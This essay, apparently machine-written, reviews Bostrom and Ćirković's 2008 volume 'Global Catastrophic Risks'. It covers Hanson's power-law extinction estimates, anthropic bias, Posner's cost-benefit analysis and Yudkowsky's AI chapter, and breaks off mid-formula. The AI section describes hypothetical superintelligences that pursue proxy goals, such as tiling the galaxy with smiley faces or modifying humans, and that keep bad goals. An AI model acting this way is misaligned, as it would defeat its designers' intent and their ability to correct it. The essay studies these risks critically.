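# Global Catastrophic Risks (2008), the Oxford University Press volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković

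## What is the book, and how did it come about?

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is a collection of 22 chapters about dangers that could do serious harm worldwide. Its subjects include asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence and totalitarian government. Bostrom is a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Ćirković is an astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. Oxford University Press published the hardback on 3 July 2008, at 576 pages and £25 according to the institute's page for the book, and a paperback in 2011.

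Accounts differ on how many people wrote the book. The institute advertised 26 experts, while the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that housed the institute, counts 25. The 22 chapters have 25 authors, because five chapters have two authors each and Ćirković and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both appear twice. The 26th contributor is Martin Rees, a cosmologist and then president of the Royal Society, who wrote only the foreword but is included in the 26 biographies at the back.

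### Origins

The project began in 2004 during a stay in Oxford, for which Ćirković thanks the Oxford Colleges Hospitality Scheme and the Open Society Foundation of Belgrade in the paperback's acknowledgements. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the book was finished, the following year. He thanks two backers for their "visionary support": James Martin, the technology writer whose gift created the Oxford Martin School, and the donor Lou Salkind. Cosma Shalizi, whom the editors call a "physicist and polymath", read an entire draft critically. Alison Jones, Jessica Churchman and Dewi Jackson of Oxford University Press guided the book "across a range of time scales", presumably a reference to the four years it took.

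The subject already had a small literature, and its best-known works each had a single author. The philosopher John Leslie, known for the Doomsday argument that humanity may not last long given our place in the order of human births, published *The End of the World* in 1996. Bostrom's 2002 paper named the worst cases "existential risks". Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) covered threats from new technology, and *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the US federal appeals judge Richard Posner, applied cost-benefit analysis. Bostrom, Rees and Posner all wrote for the 2008 volume, and the editors thank Leslie for stimulating their interest in extreme risk "many years ago". The volume was new in dividing the subject among specialists. Its editors could give volcanoes to a geologist and pandemics to a virologist, while a philosopher, cosmologist or judge writing alone had to take most of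 the volcanology and virology second-hand.

Rees begins his foreword with a 1902 lecture (which he dates to 1903) in which H. G. Wells said nobody could show why something should not "utterly destroy and end the human race and story". He then distinguishes the harm people do collectively, such as climate change and the loss of species, from the harm a few individuals could do with new technology. Among the new technologies, synthetic biology worries him most, because a lethal virus might need no organised network, "just a fanatic or a weirdo". He expected the world to confront such dangers within ten to twenty years. Rees admits that he once thought this kind of speculation irrelevant to practical policy. He now justifies taking it seriously with the reasoning people accept when they buy insurance, which is to multiply probability by consequences.

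Two weeks after publication, the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference in Oxford under the same title to raise academic interest in what it called a neglected area.

### What counts as a global catastrophic risk

Bostrom and Ćirković admit in their introduction that their central term, global catastrophic risk, "lacks a sharp definition". They use it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, qualifies even if some region escapes unscathed. They see no need for a precise cut-off between these thresholds, so the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, is a borderline case.

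Many past events count as global catastrophes by the upper threshold. The editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars, the famines of British India, the smallpox that Europeans brought to the Americas, the An Shi and Taiping rebellions, and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. The last three took place in China, so in practice the definition depends mostly on the death toll and little on geographic reach.

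A second difficulty is that some of the largest causes of death are not really risks, because they are already happening. Infectious disease caused about 15 million deaths a year when the editors wrote, and they grant that it could be called an ongoing catastrophe. They say the same of cardiovascular disease and cancer, and they attribute perhaps two-thirds of the 57 million deaths each year to ageing. They write that it would be "perverse" if the study of possible catastrophes drained attention from actual ones.

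To sort risks by severity, the editors use three variables: scope (how many people a disaster would affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. They plot scope against intensity on a grid:

- **Scope** runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, which means that the harm reaches everyone who could live in the future as well as those alive now.
- **Intensity** runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

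The book uses a grid to classify risks by scope and intensity. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and the Spanish flu was global and endurable. A global catastrophic risk is one that is at least global in scope and endurable or worse in intensity. The grid is sometimes inconsistent with the book's death counts, since it classifies genocide as a local disaster while the list of past global catastrophes includes the Nazi genocides.

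Existential risks are the most severe class, in which the harm is both trans-generational and terminal. They would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity died out or never properly recovered. The editors give several reasons for treating this class separately. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster by living through it, so precautions have to come first. How much worse it would be than a lesser catastrophe depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist, and philosophers disagree about that. The historical record is also a poor guide because only those who survived are there to observe the past, which the editors call an observation selection effect. The editors produced the book partly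 to encourage work on existential risks, but they chose the wider subject of global catastrophic risks as a broader foundation.

The editors also count risks that may turn out not to exist. A particle accelerator probably cannot destroy the Earth. But as long as we are not certain of that, it poses a risk relative to what we know, much as an empty cave is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a lion is inside.

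### Why study them together?

Bostrom and Ćirković ask whether their subject is any more coherent than "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They answer on causal, methodological and practical grounds.

Different disasters can do their damage in the same way. Large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot or fine particles into the atmosphere and cool the climate. Rampino (2008) uses simulations of nuclear winter to estimate what happened after the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago. He expects a comparable eruption to cool the globe by 3–5°C for several years and ruin harvests. Napier (2008) describes a similar failure of agriculture after the impact of an object one or two kilometres across. A larger food reserve would help in all three cases. When the book came out, the world's grain stock was enough for about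 two months, but Rampino envisages the loss of several growing seasons.

Social disruption is another link between the risks, since much of the harm from a plague or a terrorist attack would come from its effects on social order. The editors accept that this does not apply to every hazard. With a particle accelerator disaster or a hostile superintelligence, they write, we may be "either completely safe or altogether doomed", with little middle ground in which society's response would matter.

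The methodological part is that the same errors recur across subjects. Psychologists' findings on how people misjudge risk apply to both asteroids and viruses, and so does the question of how far to trust experts who have a stake in the answer.

The practical reason to cover these risks in one book is to help set priorities. Attention is scarce and precautions cost money, so someone has to compare the dangers. People who look at one danger at a time may fixate on whichever is in fashion, or reduce one risk in a way that increases another. This is probably the strongest reason for having such a book, but comparison is also what the book does least well. Nobody in it converts the estimates to a common scale. Napier compares the risk per person with that of air travel, Rampino gives an average interval between eruptions, Bryan Caplan offers personal probabilities for totalitarianism, and Yudkowsky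 says that no statistics exist from which to calculate a figure for AI.

In their conclusion, the editors roughly order the risks. They name pandemic disease as a major current risk, and list nuclear war, misused biotechnology, social or economic collapse and perhaps nuclear terrorism as substantial already or within about a decade. Molecular manufacturing, AI and totalitarianism might become prominent later, and each could be existential. To the editors, the most likely global catastrophes all seem to arise from human activity. They warn that the number of pages on a risk does not indicate its importance, and acknowledge that the book leans towards smaller, better-studied dangers. They also admit in a footnote that large-scale conventional war deserved a chapter but has none.

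### The four parts

After the introduction, Part I has eight background chapters. The astrophysicist Fred Adams describes the long-term future of the planet, where complex life has perhaps 0.9 to 1.5 billion years left, and the evolutionary biologist Christopher Wills writes about human evolution. James Hughes, a sociologist, describes how beliefs about the end of the world distort thinking about real dangers. Yudkowsky covers cognitive biases, and Ćirković covers observation selection effects. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer, and Peter Taylor, who had spent 25 years in the City of London, mostly in insurance, explain how their professions analyse risk. Posner discusses public policy.

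The other three parts deal with particular hazards. The editors say this division is only for convenience. Pandemics, for instance, are in the part on unintended consequences because germs now spread along human travel routes. The table gives the main conclusion of each hazard chapter.

| Chapter and subject | Author and field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Part II: Nature** | | |
| 10. Super-volcanoes | Michael Rampino, geology | At least one super-eruption every 50,000 years on average; the main danger is famine |
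| 11. Comets and asteroids | William Napier, astronomy | Risk per person similar to that of air travel, but a large impact could end civilisation |
| 12. Supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, cosmic rays | Arnon Dar, astrophysics | No known source in the Galaxy threatens life in the foreseeable future |
| **Part III: Unintended consequences** | | |
| 13. Climate change | David Frame and Myles Allen, climate physics | Dangerous and hard to quantify, but probably endurable |
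| 14. Pandemics | Edwin Kilbourne, virology | Controllable with known methods, barring extreme mutation, if governments fund vaccines and surveillance |
| 15. Artificial intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theory | Potentially existential unless researchers first learn to give AI beneficial goals |
| 16. Physics experiments and runaway technology | Frank Wilczek, theoretical physics | Accelerator disasters are unrealistic; self-reproducing machines and autonomous robots deserve more concern |
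| 17. Social collapse | Robin Hanson, economics | Collapse could multiply the harm of other disasters; refuges might prevent extinction |
| **Part IV: Hostile acts** | | |
| 18. Nuclear war | Joseph Cirincione, nuclear policy | Still a serious threat; abolition depends on settling regional conflicts |
| 19. Nuclear terrorism | Gary Ackerman and William Potter, terrorism and non-proliferation | Preventable; could be a global catastrophe in some circumstances, but hardly an existential one |
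| 20. Biotechnology | Ali Nouri, molecular biology, and Christopher Chyba, astrophysics and security | The means to make dangerous pathogens are spreading and need several layers of oversight |
| 21. Nanotechnology | Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Existing techniques add no new global risk; factories that build atom by atom could arm many actors with doomsday weapons |
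| 22. Totalitarianism | Bryan Caplan, economics | A lasting world dictatorship is unlikely while many countries remain independent, but might be worse than extinction |

The contributors are a mixed group. Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2004 and Kilbourne developed influenza vaccines, while Yudkowsky, Phoenix and Treder worked at small organisations outside the universities on technologies that did not yet exist. The editors defend this mix by arguing that "scientific" and "speculative" risks lie on a continuum, and that a book limited to hazards with good data would leave out many of the largest.

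Several of the scientists are reassuring about their own subjects. The editors wanted this too, since it is useful to learn that a risk is small and how someone established it. Wilczek (2008) considers three ways an accelerator might destroy the planet and finds all of them implausible. Cosmic rays more energetic than anything physicists can produce have struck the Earth throughout its history without destroying it. Dar (2008) is equally reassuring about exploding stars. He is less reliable on the climate, where he suggests that solar activity may be driving the current warming. This is at odds with the next chapter, which treats greenhouse gas emissions as the problem to be solved, a view that the evidence from climate science strongly supports.

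In the climate chapter, Frame and Allen (2008) think that a rise of 4°C would probably be dangerous, but not necessarily "catastrophic in the sense of being a terminal threat". They write that the challenges for our descendants "look tough, but endurable". The editors would still count an endurable disaster of global scope as a global catastrophe, so this is only a reason not to class climate change as an existential risk. Even that conclusion is tentative. Experts asked how likely such warming would be to shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation gave answers from about 0% to 60%, and Frame and Allen say they do not know how to build such possibilities into a forecast. Rees, in the foreword, thinks that the worst case should weigh most heavily with policymakers, while the editors complain that global warming takes up "a disproportionate fraction of the attention given to global risks".

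## How do Hanson and other contributors reason about disasters that have never happened?

Nobody has data on a disaster that killed most of humanity, so contributors who want to estimate the likelihood of one must do so indirectly. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extrapolates from smaller disasters. Ćirković asks how far anyone can trust a record that only survivors could have kept. Posner multiplies a guessed probability by a guessed loss, and Yudkowsky collects experiments on the mistakes people make when they make such estimates. Hanson's chapter is the most ambitious of the four. Its general warning about very large disasters holds up fairly well, but its estimate of the odds of extinction depends almost entirely on one modelling choice for which he has little evidence.

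### Why a disruption can turn into a collapse

Hanson (2008) thinks most of the harm from a very large disaster may come from the social collapse that follows it. He uses "social collapse" to mean a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it.

Much of Hanson's explanation concerns capital, which he uses to mean soil and ore, buildings and machines, skills, and the ways people have found to coordinate. The value of each kind depends on the others. A nuclear engineer's skills may earn millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A modern economy needs electricity, water, food, transport, medicine and sewage systems all at once, and Hanson argues that losing any one of them for long enough could make the rest fail. Disasters also change the value of goods. After a hurricane, fuel, timber and fresh water become much more valuable, so the people who happen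 to own them gain while others lose. This causes resentment, which encourages theft and makes people resist the price rises that would otherwise ration what is left.

Cooperation also weakens in a crisis, because people behave well partly because they expect to need each other later, and the future matters less to them when their lives are threatened. Hanson imagines a judge who would normally refuse a bribe but takes one when his survival is at stake. Thieves then expect to go unpunished, and other people stop investing in anything a thief could take. Leaders who foresee this have a reason to play down the disaster, but the public knows that and discounts what they say.

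The historical evidence is thinner. Hanson cites the Maya, who abandoned their cities during a century of reduced rain despite long experience of drought, and research by the economist Dani Rodrik finding that fairly small external shocks led to much larger falls in growth. But he also notes that places with good institutions and habits of cooperation can recover quickly from wars that devastate almost everything else. A disruption can therefore cause a disproportionate collapse, but Hanson has no estimate of how often one of a given size would do so.

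### The power law

To estimate how often very large disasters happen, Hanson uses a power law. The chance of seeing, within a short period, a disaster whose severity S exceeds some level s is

P(S > s) = k·s^(−α)

Here k sets the overall frequency, and the exponent α sets how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, disasters ten times as large are a tenth as common, and disasters in every size range do the same total harm. If α is below 1, frequency falls more slowly than size rises. For war deaths Hanson uses an exponent of 0.41, so wars that kill ten times as many people are only about 2.6 times rarer and account for about 3.9 times as many expected deaths. The table repeats this calculation for his other exponents.

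| Disaster | Exponent for deaths | Expected deaths in each tenfold size range, relative to the range below |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, tornadoes | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Floods | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| Wars, earthquakes | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | 5.5 |

If these laws hold for even the largest events, most expected deaths from wars and plagues will come from a few enormous ones. Hanson concludes that anyone willing to spend money on preventing small wars should spend far more on preventing huge ones. The two aims can conflict. He suggests, for example, that letting countries have nuclear weapons may discourage small wars but encourage large ones.

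Hanson admits that the power laws are only known to hold within the range of the data, and that a different curve, such as the lognormal, may fit better. Extrapolating to much larger disasters is hard to believe for earthquakes, because a fault can only release so much energy and only the people near it are in danger. His figure for plagues comes from two familiar childhood diseases, which are a poor guide to a new pathogen. The extrapolation is most plausible for wars, since nuclear weapons remove any obvious physical limit on the death toll.

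The exponent is about 1 for earthquake energy but 0.41 for earthquake deaths, so deaths are much more concentrated in the largest events than energy is. Hanson says that this may, but need not, reflect social collapse. A few lines later he treats the deaths as seemingly due to collapse, which is too quick, because deaths also depend on how many people live near the fault and how well their buildings withstand shaking.

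### Extending the law to the whole population

A pure power law gives some probability to disasters that kill more people than exist, so Hanson considers two ways of capping the death toll at the world population.

With a hard cut-off, D = min(T, S), so any disaster with a severity of at least T kills everyone. (The book and the preprint, Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), both have "max" instead of "min". This must be a slip, since with "max" even the smallest disaster would kill everyone.) With Hanson's figures for war, the hard cut-off gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year.

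The soft cut-off is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

When S is small, D is almost equal to S, and the original law is unchanged. A disaster with S equal to T kills half the population, and one nine times as severe kills 90%. The number of survivors, L = T − D, works out as T²/(S + T), which is close to T²/S when S is very large. Fewer than s people survive, then, only if S exceeds about T²/s. Putting that into the power law gives

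P(L < s) = k′·s^α, where k′ = k·T^(−2α)

The same exponent also describes how quickly the odds fall as the number of survivors shrinks. Hanson reports a yearly chance of less than 1 in 3 million that nobody survives, and 1 in 500,000 that fewer than 100 people do. These figures are rough. With a starting chance of exactly 1 in 1,000 and a population of 6.6 billion, the formula gives about 1 in 1.6 million for fewer than 100 survivors. But this threefold difference is small compared with the 500-fold gap between the odds at his two cut-offs.

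With a hard cut-off, survival depends only on how strong the disaster is. With a soft one, it also depends on differences between people, such as how remote, wealthy, healthy or well armed they are. That is plausible, but the only evidence Hanson cites for this shape of curve is a study of bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressure.

Later work on war supports the heavy tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, scaling the deaths to today's population. The tail is so heavy that the average death toll would appear infinite if the size of the population did not limit it. Pasquale Cirillo's section of *Forecasting* (2020) also reports tails that correspond to an exponent below 1 in Hanson's notation. To account for the limit, Cirillo and Taleb convert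 the death tolls to a scale with no upper bound, fit the tail there and convert back. They find that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst ones.

This supports Hanson's warning about large wars but not his odds of extinction. Under Cirillo and Taleb's conversion, the number of survivors falls exponentially as severity rises, while under Hanson's soft cut-off it falls only in inverse proportion. With Hanson's war figures, Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives a chance of about 1 in 3,300 a year that fewer than 100 people survive. They designed the formula to estimate averages, so this is not a serious forecast, but it illustrates how little the data constrain the answer. The deadliest conflict in their list, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed 19% of the world's population, and at that level all three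 methods give similar results.

The long gap since the last world war is also weak evidence that large wars have become less likely. Aaron Clauset points out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that averages of power-law data can drift for long periods in ways that look like a trend.

### The case for refuges

Hanson assumes that humanity needs about 100 survivors living close together, since groups of around 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the New World. With the soft cut-off, halving that requirement multiplies the yearly odds of extinction by 2^(−0.41), or about 0.75, which is the 25% reduction he reports. He also claims, in both the preprint and the printed chapter, that cutting the requirement a hundredfold, from 1,000 people to 10, would make extinction fifty times less likely. But his model gives a factor of 100^0.41, or about 6.6,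 and a factor of fifty would need an exponent of about 0.85. A 6.6-fold reduction would still be valuable, but the mistake greatly overstates the benefit of the measure he cares about most.

Hanson imagines a refuge of secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to keep desperate people out. A sperm bank might supply the genetic diversity that a small group lacks. Stocking the refuge with machines and textbooks would be a waste, because a hundred people cannot run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Hanson would rather fill it with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, rotate them to keep their skills fresh, and run trials to test whether they can return to a simple way of life. He expects that survivors who reached the growth rate of early farmers would recover today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

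If the hard cut-off is right, Hanson sees little point in preparing for extinction, since almost no disaster would leave humanity near the borderline. This conclusion seems too strict, because a good refuge would make a few people much harder to kill than everyone else. Recovery is also less certain than he suggests. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) calls the long-term harm of a collapse, compared with extinction, a major uncertainty that researchers have hardly analysed. Some researchers think survivors would very probably rebuild, but Baum's earlier work is less optimistic.

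### Is the past a fair sample?

Hanson takes the record of past disasters more or less at face value. Ćirković (2008) argues that this is a mistake for any disaster severe enough to have prevented our existence. Let P be the probability that such a disaster struck during some past period, and Q the probability that the line leading to humans would survive it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the disaster happened, given that we exist, is

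PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 suffer the disaster and 50 of those still produce people, along with the 500 that escaped it. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9%, have the disaster in their past. People who took that as the underlying probability would put it at 0.09 when it was really 0.5. As Q approaches zero, the share with a disaster in their past also approaches zero, however dangerous the world is. (The printed chapter describes Q as the chance of extinction, which makes nonsense of the formula. Ćirković's earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), defines it correctly as the chance of survival.)

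Ćirković objects to the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle accelerators because every observer would find their own planet unharmed, even if cosmic-ray collisions often caused disasters. His objection is strongest for a disaster that would wipe out everything within reach, such as a collapse of the vacuum to a lower energy state. If a disaster would destroy only a single planet, astronomers could check whether other planets and moons were still there. For natural hazards, he recommends estimating risk from causes, such as the orbits of asteroids, as well as from traces, such as craters on Earth.

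Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. Earth is younger than most planets of its kind. If sterilising catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, so Earth's late formation suggests that they happen at most about once in a billion years. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, denies that we can use Earth's age to infer the rate of disasters that destroy single planets.

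The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe a past extinction does not bias estimates that use the historical record. A commenter on the forum thread *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* supports this view by arguing that the disaster rate affects our existence only through the disasters that actually happen. Once geologists know whether one happened, our existence therefore adds nothing to what they know about the rate.

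What we can learn from the absence of a past disaster depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence. Suppose an unsurvivable disaster had either a 50% or a 1% chance of happening in the past, and we find no trace of it. If survival is evidence, this favours the 1%, because we were more likely to survive if the risk was low. If we take survival for granted, we learn nothing, since we would have found no trace either way. Counting survival as evidence seems more reasonable, and it makes Ćirković's result much less worrying, though his arithmetic is still correct. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the bias against several such objections.

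Changes in humanity may matter more than this dispute. Baum calculates that 200,000 years without extinction imply a natural extinction risk of about 2 in a million a year, and cites research in which correcting for survivorship made little difference. But for nearly all of that time there were no power grids or global food markets to fail, so the record is weak evidence of how modern civilisation would cope.

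### Posner's price for the end of the world

Posner (2008) thinks that cost-benefit analysis is useful even when the probabilities are deeply uncertain. His test case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which began operating on Long Island in 2000. Physicists had considered whether its collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of quarks that could convert all the matter it touched. Over ten years, his figures are as follows:

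- Construction cost $600 million, and running costs of $130 million a year add $1.3 billion.
- Posner values human extinction at $600 trillion and puts its probability at 1 in 10 million a year, an expected loss of $60 million a year or $600 million in total.
- He guesses that the research is worth $250 million a year, or $2.5 billion in total.

The collider's costs and benefits both come to exactly $2.5 billion, although Posner says it is "easily shown" that the costs exceed the benefits. The costs are greater only if one discounts future sums, because the construction costs come first.

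Posner's weakest assumption is the probability of disaster. One team of physicists had put the risk at no more than about 1 in 500 million a year, and another had offered upper bounds that included about 1 in 5 million. Posner's "best guess" lies between these numbers, but both are upper bounds, so the real risk could be far below either. The collider easily passes his cost-benefit test at 1 in 500 million but fails it badly at 1 in 5 million. He also calls his estimate of the research's value a "wild guess".

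The price he puts on extinction has the opposite effect. It comes to about $100,000 for each person then alive and includes little or nothing for future generations, though elsewhere in the chapter he values an American life at $7 million. At that price, a risk of 1 in a trillion a year has an expected cost of just $600 a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes that a man-made risk of this size is small enough to be reassuring, because accepting it would be very inconsistent with the rules for hazards such as radiation.

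Posner's method works better in reverse, as a check on budgets. The US government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent bioterrorism, and he estimates that the worst plausible attack would cost $1 quadrillion. Dividing the spending by that cost gives an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year, which he thinks is too low. He adds that this does not prove the budget should rise, because more spending might not make anyone safer.

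### Why people misjudge these risks

In his chapter on cognitive biases (2008), Yudkowsky gives a reason to distrust figures like Posner's. He suggests that when an expert puts the odds of something at a million to one without good statistics or a well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws on research into overconfidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers. About 20 of 1,000 ranges should have missed the correct answer, but 426 did. In another group, training reduced the share of misses from 34% to 19%, still far above the expected 2%.

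People also tend to find detailed stories more likely than vague ones, even though every added detail makes a story less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group, asked about a break in relations together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, gave a higher probability. Yudkowsky warns that vivid scenarios can therefore draw money away from general precautions. Extinction could come from many causes, including ones nobody has thought of, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen.

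Scope neglect may matter most for policy. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People also neglect scope when human lives are at risk, though less completely. When researchers increased the stated risk from drinking water 600-fold, people offered four times as much to remove it.

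Other psychologists had replicated much of this by 2008. A review of 34 experiments found that overconfidence was the norm, and the preference for detailed stories persisted in several experiments that tested other explanations, including some in which people bet real money. The studies of scope neglect covered lakes, wilderness and human deaths as well as birds. But Yudkowsky called the results "robust" based on work done before the large replication projects of the 2010s, which failed to reproduce a number of well-known findings in psychology.

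Yudkowsky himself extends the findings from experiments about saving birds and answering trivia questions to human extinction. He acknowledges that no experiments had yet studied how people think about existential risk, and says some should. It seems to him that very large numbers of deaths make people think differently, so that people who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive. He also warns readers against using the research only on their opponents. As an example of his own overconfidence, he cites a forecast he now calls "complete gibberish", in which he gave a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025.

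## What does Yudkowsky's chapter on AI argue, and how has it held up?

In his other chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky makes an argument about what advanced AI would be like and what its builders would have to get right. He gives no date for its arrival and no figure for the danger. At the time, he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small group in Palo Alto that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Two draft papers* (2006), he asked several mailing lists for comments on a draft of the chapter and called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, his term for an AI built to have specified, beneficial goals.

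Yudkowsky's warning that people might build powerful AI without understanding it has held up well. He was mostly wrong about the methods they would use, and nobody yet knows whether AI will improve itself as abruptly as he expected.

### Power without human motives

People predict each other by imagining what they would do in the other person's place. Yudkowsky (2006), in the August draft of the chapter, argues that this only works for minds built like our own. Humans share complex mental machinery because it can evolve only if nearly everyone already has the parts. If an adaptation needs ten genes and only half the population has each one, just 1 person in 1,024 inherits all ten. Two AI designs need not have so much in common.

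People find it hard to stop thinking of machines in human terms. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. People still thought of it in strongly human terms, though less so than people who heard the same stories about God.

However, we can't infer from the range of possible minds which ones people will build. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and converse much more like people than Yudkowsky's argument would lead one to expect. This doesn't mean their motives are human, but the resemblance makes it easier to assume that they are.

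Yudkowsky also thinks people underestimate intelligence, because the word makes them think of Einstein rather than the difference between humans and mice. Human intelligence produced guns, so the fact that a clever professor is no match for one doesn't show that intelligence is weak. Persuasion and long-term strategy depend on the brain as much as chess does. A mind far beyond ours could therefore do much more good or harm than people expect, which is why the title has both "positive" and "negative" in it. He thinks AI might be humanity's best protection against the other dangers in the book.

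Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a mind will do something just because it could, a mistake he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This leaves out any reason for the superintelligence to want them. People make the same mistake when they expect AI to wipe us out, or to cure diseases, just because it could.

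Yudkowsky writes about optimization processes, systems that hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, to avoid assuming that an AI has human-like wants. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict where you will end up but not the turns. Natural selection is also an optimization process, though it has no mind. He argues that AI researchers need to choose one process and have good grounds for believing that its effects will be beneficial. Similarly, engineers can design a bridge that carries 30 tons without being able to tell whether an arbitrary structure could.

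People often told Yudkowsky that building a friendly AI was impossible, because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He answers that being able to change its goals does not give an AI a reason to do so. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people live. This is a good reply, but it also means that an AI with a bad goal would have a reason to keep that goal.

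### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divides failures into philosophical and technical ones, and admits that the border is thin. A philosophical failure is building the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who sincerely believes in communism and builds an AI to bring it about. An AI could work out that the Earth orbits the Sun even if its programmers believed the opposite. But if they gave it communism as a fixed decision, evidence that communism made people miserable would not change its course. His earlier paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had suggested a better target, roughly that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

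In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them and found that it classified the other half perfectly. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photos were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

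He says the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. The statistical point holds even if the story is false. If the training and test photos share a quirk, a perfect test score cannot show which pattern the network has learned.

### The argument over smiling faces

Yudkowsky's real-world example of a technical failure was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. Yudkowsky asks whether a superintelligence with this goal would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work, but once it was powerful, it could get them more easily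 by making the pictures.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which an AI learns from rewards, with one kind of neural network.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that "the AI *is* the code", so nobody hands it the code to look over and correct. He expanded on this in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of training photos is compatible with a vast number of these sortings, and which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises. People reject the molecular smiley because it isn't what they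 want, but the photos don't contain that information.

Yudkowsky's case is stronger than Hibbard's, though his counting argument proves less than he suggests. Learning systems strongly favour some patterns over others and often generalise well, so we cannot infer how likely a mistake is from the number of possible mistakes. His main point does not depend on that argument. A superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face, as Hibbard insists, and still have no reason to care about the difference.

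In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) never accepted the objection about smiley faces, but he admitted a different error, which was that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He concluded that the smiley argument was moot. But the error he admitted is very similar to the smiley-face problem, because the AI would again achieve its stated goal in a way its designer never intended.

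### Fermi's reactor

Programmers could correct such mistakes one at a time if AI grew powerful slowly. Yudkowsky thinks it might grow powerful quickly, because an AI that improves its own design gets better at making further improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion."

Yudkowsky compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Nine years earlier the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The team added graphite and uranium layer by layer, and Fermi calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. What mattered was k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. If each improvement to an AI triggers k more, the total is

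1 + k + k² + k³ + …

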